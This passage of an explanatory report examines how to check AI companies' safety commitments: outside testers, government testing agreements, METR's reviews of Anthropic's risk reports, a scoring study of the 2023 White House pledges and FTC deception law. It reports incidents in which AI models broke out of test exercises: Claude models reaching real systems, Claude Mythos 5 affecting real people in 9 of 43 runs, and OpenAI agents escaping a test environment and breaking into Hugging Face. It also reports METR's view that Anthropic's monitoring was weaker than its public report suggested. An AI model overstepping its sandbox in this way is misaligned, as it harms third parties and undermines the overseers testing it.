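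The scores have some other limits. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%, as the study discloses. Anthropic's score applies to version 2.2, so it reflects the pause commitment that the company has since dropped. Stelling and colleagues took each framework at face value and didn't score whether the company followed it, so xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 didn't affect its score of 16%.

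## Checking claims about outside testing

Outside testers can learn how a company's models and safeguards behave in practice, which readers can't learn from a published framework. Both the 2023 White House text and the Seoul best practices call for outside testing.

A reader learns very little from a sentence such as "external experts tested this model". It would be true whether government scientists spent six weeks attacking the unreleased model with its safeguards off or a contractor spent two days trying the finished product after launch.

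### Three kinds of tester

A paid contractor does work the developer commissions, such as trying to get weapons advice out of a model or building a hacking exercise for it. Google's outside testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro were paid contractors. Contractors may know a subject better than the developer's own staff, but they could lose the next job if their report is harsh.

An independent evaluator, such as METR, publishes its findings under its own name and depends on its reputation more than on any one client. But it relies on the company for access, which the company can withdraw.

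Government institutes don't need a developer's money, and some can test models against classified information. The two main ones are UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the US Commerce Department. CAISSI was first called the US AI Safety Institute, then CAISI, and took its current name in autumn 2026. Both institutes answer to politicians, and neither had the legal power to demand a model when it began.

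Outside testing can also go wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four break-ins by the company's models to hacking exercises built by one outside partner. Claude was told in the exercises that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

### Four questions about any claim

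1. Who tested the model? If the company names the tester, a reporter can ask the tester whether the company's account is right. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company argues that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. A contractor that earns most of its income from one developer would fail that test.
2. When did the testing happen? Only testing before release can affect the decision to release, which rules out UK AISI's work on the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.
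3. What could the tester see? Someone who tests the finished product measures the model and its safeguards together. Someone who tests the model without safeguards learns what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed. Neither test can replace the other, and neither shows how well the company monitors models that only its staff use.
4. Who controls publication? The company may be able to veto a report, cut parts of it or do nothing at all. A government may also keep the results to itself.

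A UK AISI test of Claude Mythos 5 does well on access and publication. The institute tested the model without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

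UK AISI published this result itself on 4 August 2026, although it reflected badly on the institute's own methods. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time. Anthropic published its own analysis in October, alongside a further report from the institute, so readers can compare the two accounts. A tester that publishes problems with its own methods is also more credible when it reports favourable findings about a model.

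### The Bletchley agreement

Britain obtained its first promise of access before UK AISI existed. In June 2023, according to Morrison, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access to new models. At Bletchley that November, Sunak announced a broader agreement under which leading developers and governments would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released", as quoted by the Center for AI Safety.

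Neither the government nor the companies seem to have published a text of this agreement, and accounts differ on who joined it. Computer Weekly counts four developers, while Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government* lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that agreed to voluntary testing. Anyone who accuses Microsoft or Amazon of breaking the Bletchley promise would therefore first need evidence that the company had joined the agreement.

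Companies and officials also described the agreement differently. In February 2024, China Daily relayed a Financial Times report in which unnamed people close to the companies said the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a release because of the institute's tests. The companies also wanted the institute to work faster. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, responded that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released".

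Both sides could be right, because Hogarth was talking about access and the companies' sources about what happens after a bad result. If both are, a company could keep its promise by handing over a model, reading the institute's criticisms and releasing the model unchanged.

Most developers were slow even to give the institute access to their models. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to do so, and the Center for AI Safety identified the three as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Only Google DeepMind had let the institute test a model before release.

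The companies' comments to Politico suggest they didn't all feel bound by the same promise. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to jumping through hoops in every jurisdiction and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Jack Clark of Anthropic, which was still working out arrangements with the British, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

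The agreement covered new models, so any of the three companies that hadn't launched one since November had nothing to hand over yet. Anthropic had launched Claude 3 in March, so the case that it broke a promise is fairly strong. But without a text of the agreement, critics can only judge Anthropic against Sunak's and Hogarth's descriptions of what companies had agreed to.

UK AISI gave a more positive account in 2024. It reported "real engagement" from leading companies since Bletchley and said it had tested "a frontier model before it was deployed". That statement mentions only one model, which is consistent with Politico's account.

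Hersey (2024) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that the institute had tested sixteen models by November 2024, including one from OpenAI, although it still had no statutory footing. That total is good evidence that companies were cooperating, but not that they had kept the Bletchley promise, because the institute also tested models that were already public.

### The American agreements

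OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums with the US testing centre in August 2024. They agreed to give it access to new models before and after public release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. These agreements improved on Bletchley because it was clear who had signed and when they would provide access.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the centre in May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, its parent agency. The centre had also renegotiated its earlier agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that those with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", so at least five companies had agreements. Neither account mentions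 one with Meta, which is odd given what Clegg had said two years earlier.

Three of the four questions get fairly good answers under the May 2026 terms:

- **Who tests:** the centre, with evaluators from elsewhere in government sometimes taking part.
- **When:** before release, with further assessment afterwards. By May the centre had completed more than forty evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.
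- **Access:** developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

NIST describes the agreements as a way to improve products voluntarily and keep the government informed, and its announcement includes no promise to publish results.

The following month, Trump administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the president's latest executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to the Wall Street Journal, which cited unnamed sources.

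Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits the centre with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but points out that neither federal officials nor the companies have a legal duty to listen to it. A developer could therefore give the centre everything it asked for and still release a model that worried the testers.

### Who the American testers answer to

The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The report, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes a small and unsettled organisation. The centre's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired and fired one director within days in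 April, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of the centre's parent institute was also acting as the centre's director.

A more formal change may also be under way. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, who co-leads the working group on the accord.

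Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, or that someone might soften its findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since with more money the centre might run better tests but have less freedom to discuss them.

The White House didn't answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. Instead, it cited the new Super Intelligence Force and the risk study that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers, and promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI". The concern about independence remains unanswered, although none of these reports shows that anyone has changed a finding.

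If a company says that the centre tested its model before release, and the centre confirms this, that is good evidence that the company gave the government access. The company can also cite the test when it explains, under Seoul commitment VIII, how governments take part in its risk assessments. But confirmation that a test took place doesn't show that the model did well or that the company fixed any problems the testers found.

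A company's own summary of an unpublished result deserves little weight. Suppose a company writes in its safety report that government testers "identified no major concerns". The testers may have found no concerns at all, or several that the company considered minor. Readers could once hope to compare the summary with a report from the centre, but they can't while the pause lasts.

If the centre starts publishing again, readers will need to know whether the White House approves its reports first. An administration that wants American companies to lead has a reason to prefer favourable results, so a critical report would be more convincing than a favourable one. Readers could infer very little from the absence of a report. A UK AISI test of the same model would be a useful second opinion, and the two institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together on evaluations.

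### What METR could confirm about Anthropic

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026 covering the period up to 15 July. The report raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public version of the *Risk Report* (2026) supports that estimate with a long chain of claims about what Anthropic's models can do covertly, how they behave and how well the company monitors them.

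METR read the internal version and published its opinion on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

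METR had reached a similarly split verdict in May, when it agreed that Anthropic's models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research but found the evidence in the report it reviewed inadequate to establish this (METR, 2026). A company could accurately advertise either review as "METR agrees with us", so checking such a claim requires reading METR's assessment of the evidence as well as its conclusion about the risk.

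METR's October review relied solely on Anthropic's risk report. The reviewers could judge whether the report's evidence supported its conclusions, but they couldn't independently establish that the evidence was accurate or complete. They also reviewed only the section on misalignment, so their opinion doesn't cover the report's disclosure that Anthropic had run contractors' chats without its bioweapon filters for about eleven months.

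Even so, examples that appeared only in the internal version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders can't examine those examples, but they now know that the public version probably makes the monitoring look stronger than it is.

Anthropic had engaged those reviewers before it gave METR much more access. On 15 October it announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive material, and it used that power heavily on the assessment METR published on 5 November.

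| | Review of 20 October | Assessment of 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk from misaligned models | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research |
| What METR worked from | The internal risk report only | The internal report and extensive other private data |
| Anthropic's control over the text | Could veto or redact any part | Could redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

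So METR saw more in November but could show readers less of it. Anthropic said it had removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would help its rivals. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. This right is valuable because readers who know about a gap can allow for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

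The November work is also directly relevant to Seoul commitment II, under which companies check how close their models are to their thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but called it "plausible" that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Here, too, the public and private versions of Anthropic's report gave different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the acceleration of research at "not yet by a factor of 2", whereas in the private version Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was defensible, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the figure was to two. METR doesn't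 claim certainty either, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Some critics don't accept METR as an independent check. The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and that its social ties would disqualify a financial auditor. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

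The objection about social ties looks weaker after METR's criticisms in October and November, although nobody can know what METR would have written without those ties. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably ask it to leave. METR's pilot study of four developers earlier in 2026 avoided part of this problem, because the companies had no right to approve its industry-wide findings, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) wasn't intended to provide robust accountability.

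Outside review can also help regardless of the reviewer's authority, because a company may find problems while preparing for it. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models reached real systems, and had found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

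## Scoring a company's whole record

A company can publish a good safety framework, report late on its newest model and refuse outside testers, all in the same year. To judge its whole record, someone has to score each promise and add up the results. In August 2025, Jennifer Wang of Brown University, Kayla Huang of Harvard, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford did this for the 2023 White House commitments. Several of their percentages are easy to misread.

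### From eight commitments to 480 judgements

The White House text doesn't specify how much a company must do to meet each of the eight commitments, so nobody can score them as written. The researchers divided them into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no test based on the wording of a commitment. The commitment on outside reports of flaws produced two indicators, and the one on public reporting produced seven. Scoring 16 companies on all 30 indicators requires 480 judgements.

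For evidence, they used only what each company had published about itself by 31 December 2024, such as model cards, technical reports, blog posts and policies. They also asked Perplexity, an AI search service, a standard question about each company and indicator, and reviewed the documents it found. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer, since each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish.

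Two of the four researchers independently scored all 480 pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%. All four then discussed the other 117 and settled on final scores. Wang and colleagues call the agreement substantial, which slightly overstates it. Two people who each passed half the companies at random would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording.

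The indicator on adversarial testing shows how a phrase becomes a score. Under the White House text, a company's reports should include "the results of adversarial testing" used to judge whether a model is fit to deploy. The criterion follows the word "results", so a company has to publish what its testers found, and a description of the tests isn't enough. The researchers then looked at the documents for each company's flagship model:

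- Amazon described human and automated red-teaming of its Nova models but gave no results, so it scored 0. Google and Meta scored 0 for the same reason.
- Cohere published results from a test for toxicity and bias, but nobody was attacking the model in that test, so it also scored 0.
- OpenAI published results from outside red-teamers in the safety report for its o1 model, so it scored 1.

Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia also passed, which makes five companies out of 16.

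### The totals

OpenAI came first, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%). Anthropic met 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22, and Amazon and Meta 20 each. Apple came last with 4 (13.3%), which it met by belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, describing what its models could do, and publishing research on safety and on privacy. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least 15 months before it.

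Together the companies passed 256 of the 480 tests. That gives a mean of 53.3%, or exactly 16 indicators each. (The abstracts of the study's two versions give 52% and 54%, but the individual scores add up to 53.3%.)

| Commitment | Indicators | Passes | Average | Most and fewest companies passing an indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35.4% | Outside red-teaming, 8; coverage of every listed risk, 2 |
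| 2. Information sharing | 4 | 34 of 64 | 53.1% | Joining a forum, 16; sharing with governments, 2 |
| 3. Protection of model weights | 3 | 11 of 48 | 22.9% (disputed below) | Security for weights, 5; insider threat programme, 2 |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | 2 | 11 of 32 | 34.4% | Adding AI to an existing bounty, 7; a new bounty, 4 |
| 5. Marking of AI-generated content | 4 | 59 of 64 | 92.2% | Marking images, 15; marking audio, 14 |
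| 6. Public reporting | 7 | 72 of 112 | 64.3% | Capabilities, 16; safety evaluations and adversarial results, 5 each |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 4 | 35 of 64 | 54.7% | Safety research, 12; empowered trust and safety team, 2 |
| 8. Society's largest problems | 3 | 17 of 48 | 35.4% | Research support, 9; helping citizens understand AI, 0 |
| All | 30 | 256 of 480 | 53.3% | |

The average score for public reporting combines very different results. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, and 15 listed inappropriate uses, sometimes in terms of service they would have written anyway. Only five published evaluations of severe risks.

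### Passes that companies got automatically

Content marking had the highest average score of the 2023 commitments, at 92.2%. Eight of the 16 companies passed all four indicators automatically because they had no flagship model that made audio or images. The other eight averaged 83.9%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment. Apple, the only one of them to score zero, had said it would label AI-generated images but hadn't shown that it was doing so.

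The automatic passes can distort a company's total much more. In the score grid, seven of the 14 indicators Palantir met were automatic passes, four for content marking and three for protecting model weights, because the researchers didn't consider it a frontier developer. All the companies together received 36 automatic passes. Excluding those, they passed 220 of 444 tests, or 49.5%.

Palantir also explains why the study contains two averages for the protection of model weights. The abstract gives 17%, while the results section of the conference version by Wang and colleagues gives 22.9%. The text describes eleven companies at 0% and three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) at 66.7%. The other two, Amazon and Google, each met one indicator of three, which is 33.3%. The average is therefore:

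(11 × 0 + 3 × 66.7 + 2 × 33.3) ÷ 16 = 16.7%

That rounds to 17%. The eleven companies at zero include Palantir, but the score grid shows Palantir with its three automatic passes, so it scores 100%. With that score, ten companies are at zero and the average rises to 22.9%.

The right figure for this commitment is 17%, which fits the statement in both versions of the study that no company got full marks for it. It is also more informative, because an automatic pass doesn't measure how well a company protects a model. Leaving Palantir out altogether gives 17.8%. The overall mean of 53.3% does include Palantir's three passes, and without them it would be 52.7%.

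### What a zero or a one means

A company can score zero for work it did but published no evidence of. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce all scored zero for an insider threat programme. All three offer related security services to customers, and at least one of them probably used those services to protect its own models, but none had clearly stated that it did.

Google's zero for sharing information with governments is more misleading. The researchers gave this point only to OpenAI and Anthropic, for their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind had also let UK AISI test a model before release, as Politico had reported, and this should arguably count because the White House text refers to "governments" in general. But the researchers didn't use press reports and found no lasting arrangement of this kind in Google's own documents.

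A score of zero is most ambiguous for security, because companies have good reasons not to disclose what they do. It is stronger evidence against a company when the commitment is to run a bug bounty, which has to be publicised.

A score of one can overstate compliance because it depends on the company's own account of what it did. The researchers couldn't check whether a control that a company described existed or worked. They did compare the accounts with the wording of the commitments, and sometimes disagreed with the company. Meta said it had kept the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the indicator covers only information that goes beyond public disclosure. Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty without specifying that the bounty covered its AI systems.

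### How much depends on the criteria

Some criteria are stricter than the commitments. To pass the indicator on safety evaluations, a company had to report tests for severe risks such as weapons or child safety. Apple, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had all published some safety results but scored zero. The White House text mentions dangerous capabilities only as an example of what to include, so a more lenient scorer could have passed all five, doubling the number of passes. The strict reading fits the commitment's purpose better, but choosing it lowered each of the five companies' scores by a point.

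The separate scores for new and extended bug bounties are harder to defend, since the commitment requires only one of the two. Google, Meta, Amazon, Adobe and Inflection each did one and got half marks. If doing either one had earned full marks, the average would have been 50% instead of 34.4%.

The researchers also seem to have applied some criteria unevenly. Cohere passed the indicator on reporting limitations because its model card listed the languages the model supports. OpenAI failed it because its description of limitations wasn't comprehensive, although its report on o1 discussed several safety problems. Amazon and Meta didn't get the point for covering every listed risk in their red-teaming because their documents didn't mention self-replication or tool use. Anthropic got the point, although the reason recorded for its pass doesn't mention those risks either.

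Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, and the two scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company. Only three indicators separate OpenAI in first place from Microsoft in fourth, so the order of the top four means little. The text of the study's longer version lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all at 83.3%, which contradicts its score grid. The gap of 21 indicators between OpenAI and Apple is far too wide for such errors to explain.

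The scores also don't show whether a company reported on time. The researchers judged one flagship model per company as of a single cut-off date, so a report published three weeks late would have earned the same credit as one published at launch. Some of the flagships were odd choices. Microsoft's was Phi-4, a small model, and Google's was Gemini 1.0, which was a year old by the cut-off.

### Earlier checks and newer indexes

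The best-known earlier check came out in July 2024, a year after the first companies signed. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment, and all but Inflection replied. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, public reporting and rewards for outsiders who find flaws. Merve Hickok, an expert on AI and democracy who commented on the findings, saw some good practices but thought the companies were "nowhere near where we need them to be", according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Hickok*. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called the companies' adherence "patchy", drawing on assessments by Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher.

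Wang and colleagues, who relied on what companies had published, reached largely the same conclusions as Heikkilä, a reporter who relied on what companies told her. Both sources are the companies' own accounts, so the agreement is less reassuring than if one of the checks had examined the companies' internal practices.

Neither check covers anything after 2024. Two general indexes are more recent, though they measure different things. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts read the evidence and grade each company in each area, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades. It also sends companies a questionnaire, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai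 (formerly Zhipu) answered.

This method handles mixed conduct better than Wang and colleagues' method, which gave companies credit for any constructive step. The institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable as written but judged that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. However, the individual grades are confidential, so readers can't trace a grade back to its reasons, whereas Wang and colleagues published a justification for every score.

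Very little of the index concerns commitments to governments. One of its 37 indicators covers the Seoul commitments and another covers the G7 reporting scheme. Companies can also earn credit for answering the institute's questionnaire and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, though they hadn't promised any government they would do either. A failing grade therefore isn't evidence that a company broke a commitment.

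The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much companies disclose. The 2025 edition, described in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, from training data and computing power to the effects of a model's use. Klyman and Bommasani also worked on this index, whose first edition inspired the White House study. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) discloses that Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised its scores.

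The average score was 40 out of 100, a marked fall from the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). AIgazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops* reports that IBM scored 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, came second with 72. xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. *Transparency in AI is on the decline* says they share nothing about their models' risks or what they do to reduce them.

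| Check | Evidence up to | Companies | What it measures | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Technology Review | July 2024 | 7 | Companies' answers on the White House commitments | No ranking | No ranking |
| Wang and colleagues | December 2024 | 16 | Public evidence of keeping the White House commitments | OpenAI, 83.3% | Apple, 13.3% |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | 2025 | 13 | Disclosure about how companies build models and how people use them | IBM, 95 of 100 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 of 100 |
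| AI Safety Index | June 2026 | 9 | Experts' opinion of safety practices | Anthropic, C+ | Mistral, F |

The White House study and the AI Safety Index partly agree on how to rank the only four companies that appear in both. The study's order is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the index swaps the first two. This is about as much agreement as anyone could expect, because the top scores in the study were so close. The AI Safety Index also gives a failing grade to xAI, which scored very poorly on transparency.

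The results conflict most clearly for IBM, which has the highest transparency score but met only 16 of the White House indicators, fewer than any of the six leaders in that study. IBM did well on transparency largely because it gave outside researchers enough detail to recreate how it prepared its training data. The White House commitments don't mention such disclosure, but they do require red-teaming, and IBM failed all three indicators for that. Submitting its own transparency report may also have helped IBM's transparency score. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven companies, including IBM, submitted their own reports, while the index team had to prepare them for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

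A company that advertises its high rank in one of these indexes may therefore have done badly on what another measures. None of the newer indexes replaces the White House study, which nobody seems to have repeated with evidence from after 2024.

### Did the pledges change what companies did?

Two patterns in the study might suggest that they did. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten. Early signatories also scored higher, with the July 2023 group averaging 69.0% and the September group 44.6%.

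Part of the forum members' advantage comes from the scoring. Members passed two of the information-sharing indicators because the forum exists to share information. Leaving out those two indicators for every company lowers the members' average to 72.6% and raises the others' to 42.1%, so most of the gap remains. The forum has also published technical reports, partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments, and these may have helped a little.

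A more likely explanation is the kind of company that joins. The members are large companies that build powerful general-purpose models or have the money to, and the White House wrote its commitments with such companies in mind. Many of them already had red teams and staff who wrote safety reports. Adobe and Palantir, by contrast, are in quite different businesses.

The early signers' advantage mostly reflects forum membership, because six of the seven July signatories belong to the forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the average of the group that signed two months later. This is only one company, but its score suggests that signing early didn't do much by itself. Wang and colleagues also doubt that the extra two months mattered, and suspect that the first group's business practices suited the commitments better.

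To show that the pledges changed anything, a study would need to know what companies were doing before they signed, and ideally what similar companies did without signing. This one has neither. Its standard search question asked for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signature. Some of the evidence that earned passes does date from before the company signed:

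- Salesforce passed on protecting children for its part in a task force, on the strength of a document from 2019.
- Meta passed on climate research and on AI education with two documents from 2022.
- Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI passed on outside red-teaming because they took part in a public hacking contest in August 2023, the month before they signed.

These companies did what the commitments describe, but not because they had signed them. The law firm Slaughter and May had expected this, noting in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies already red-teamed their models and published some information about them. According to the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024), Heikkilä's check also left it unclear what the commitments had changed.

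The transparency index allows a rough comparison with companies that never signed. Writer isn't one of the 16 signatories, but it scored higher than every signatory in the index except IBM. xAI and Midjourney, which also didn't sign, came last. So signing doesn't separate open companies from secretive ones, at least on an index that covers much more than the commitments do. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. The fall in the average score is weaker evidence that the pledges failed, because the 2025 edition used harder indicators and added four companies, including xAI and Midjourney.

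The agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to new models are the most likely to be a real effect of the commitments. The institute didn't exist when the first companies signed in July 2023, so sharing models with it was new behaviour of the kind the commitments describe. But only two of the 16 companies had made such an agreement by the end of 2024, which suggests that the pledge wasn't enough to produce one. The creation of the institute probably mattered more.

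Later events suggest that the most demanding promises have the least effect. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from this that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built anything durable to replace it. That describes the pause pledges fairly, but it doesn't follow that less demanding promises, such as bug bounties, are eroding too.

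### Three recommendations for the next set of commitments

Wang and colleagues end by recommending, first, that governments state in each commitment a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. This would have prevented many of the 117 disagreements. "Protect children", for example, could mean stopping a model from producing abuse imagery or limiting how young children use chatbots, and a company could reasonably claim credit for either.

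The second recommendation is to match commitments to the companies that can keep them. A promise to guard model weights makes little sense for a company that mostly uses other companies' models. The researchers suggest writing separate commitments for each company or for each role in the supply chain. They point to the 2024 White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms.

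Their third recommendation is public verification. Six months after signing, a company could publish a report listing what it did about each commitment. They praise Anthropic for a web page that matches its various commitments with its actions, but add that the page doesn't prove Anthropic met any particular standard. To show whether the commitments changed the company's behaviour, such a report would also have to give the date each practice began.

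The September 2026 accord follows this advice only in part. The December deadlines made some of its promises more precise. But Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, accepted the same duties as Anthropic, and no company has to publish what its auditor finds. If someone scored the six signatories in 2027 by the same method, most of the accord's layers would probably get a zero for lack of public evidence, whether or not the companies had built them.

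## What can follow when a commitment is broken

Companies that broke voluntary AI safety commitments have so far faced bad press, open letters and low scores in assessments. No government appears to have fined a company or taken it to court for breaking the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments or the 2026 accord, and none of those texts sets a penalty. A broken promise can still have indirect legal consequences, because a company that misdescribes its safety work may be deceiving customers or investors, and several legislatures have turned parts of the pledges into legal duties.

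### When reputation works as a sanction

Public criticism has worked best when the fix was easy. Anthropic said it still stood by its 2023 commitments after a watchdog noticed that they had disappeared from the company's website. Google named some of the outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro after the British parliamentarians' letter, and neither company had to delay a model. xAI drew heavy criticism for launching Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. A year later, it published the Grok 4.5 report late as well, though only by six days.

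A broken commitment harms a company through its reputation only if someone notices the breach, cares about it and has an alternative. A hospital choosing between two models can reject the one without a safety report, but it doesn't have that option if both developers publish late. Most people who use a free chatbot will never look for the report. A breach of a promise about internal work, such as guarding model weights, usually stays hidden until something goes wrong.

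Pressure on a developer rises sharply after a safety incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's frontier AI safety law, which the company had originally opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). By then, a coalition of 15 states was demanding an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In a letter quoted by City & State PA (2026), the states told OpenAI that it "may have violated State and federal law, including consumer protection" statutes.

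### When a broken promise counts as deception

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under a policy statement that it adopted in 1983, the agency has to show three things:

1. The company made a statement, left something out or acted in a way that was likely to mislead.
2. It was likely to mislead consumers who were behaving reasonably in the circumstances.
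3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers chose or did.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. It also presumes that express claims are material.

Suppose a company's website tells business customers, "We publish a safety report with every major model, as we promised the White House," but the company then sells a new flagship model for two months without one. The statement describes a practice, a reasonable buyer would take it literally, and a bank comparing models might well have relied on it. If the website had promised only to "work toward responsible transparency," a claim that the company misled customers would fail, because the missing report could not prove that statement false. American courts call such vague language puffery.

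The same distinction applies to the pledges. "Commit to publish reports" could support a claim, but "work toward" and "commit generally to" almost certainly couldn't. Scope clauses give companies another defence. If a company reasonably believed that a model fell outside the July 2023 clause, it is hard to argue that the company deceived anyone by publishing nothing.

A promise also isn't false when made just because the company later breaks it, so a company takes a bigger legal risk when it claims to be keeping its promises. Google made such a claim in August 2025, when it told the parliamentarians that it was fulfilling all its public commitments. Even that claim would be hard to prove false, because the promise to report had no deadline.

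The FTC has used a voluntary code against a company. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges over tracking users of Apple's Safari browser, including a charge that it had misrepresented its compliance with the code of an advertising industry group it belonged to. But the FTC could seek that money only because Google was already under an order from an earlier FTC case. A first case against an AI developer would more likely end in an order governing its future conduct, with fines if it broke the order.

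No FTC case over an AI safety pledge has become public, but the agency's chairman helps lead the federal task force that deals with the accord, so the FTC is well placed to learn what the six companies promised.

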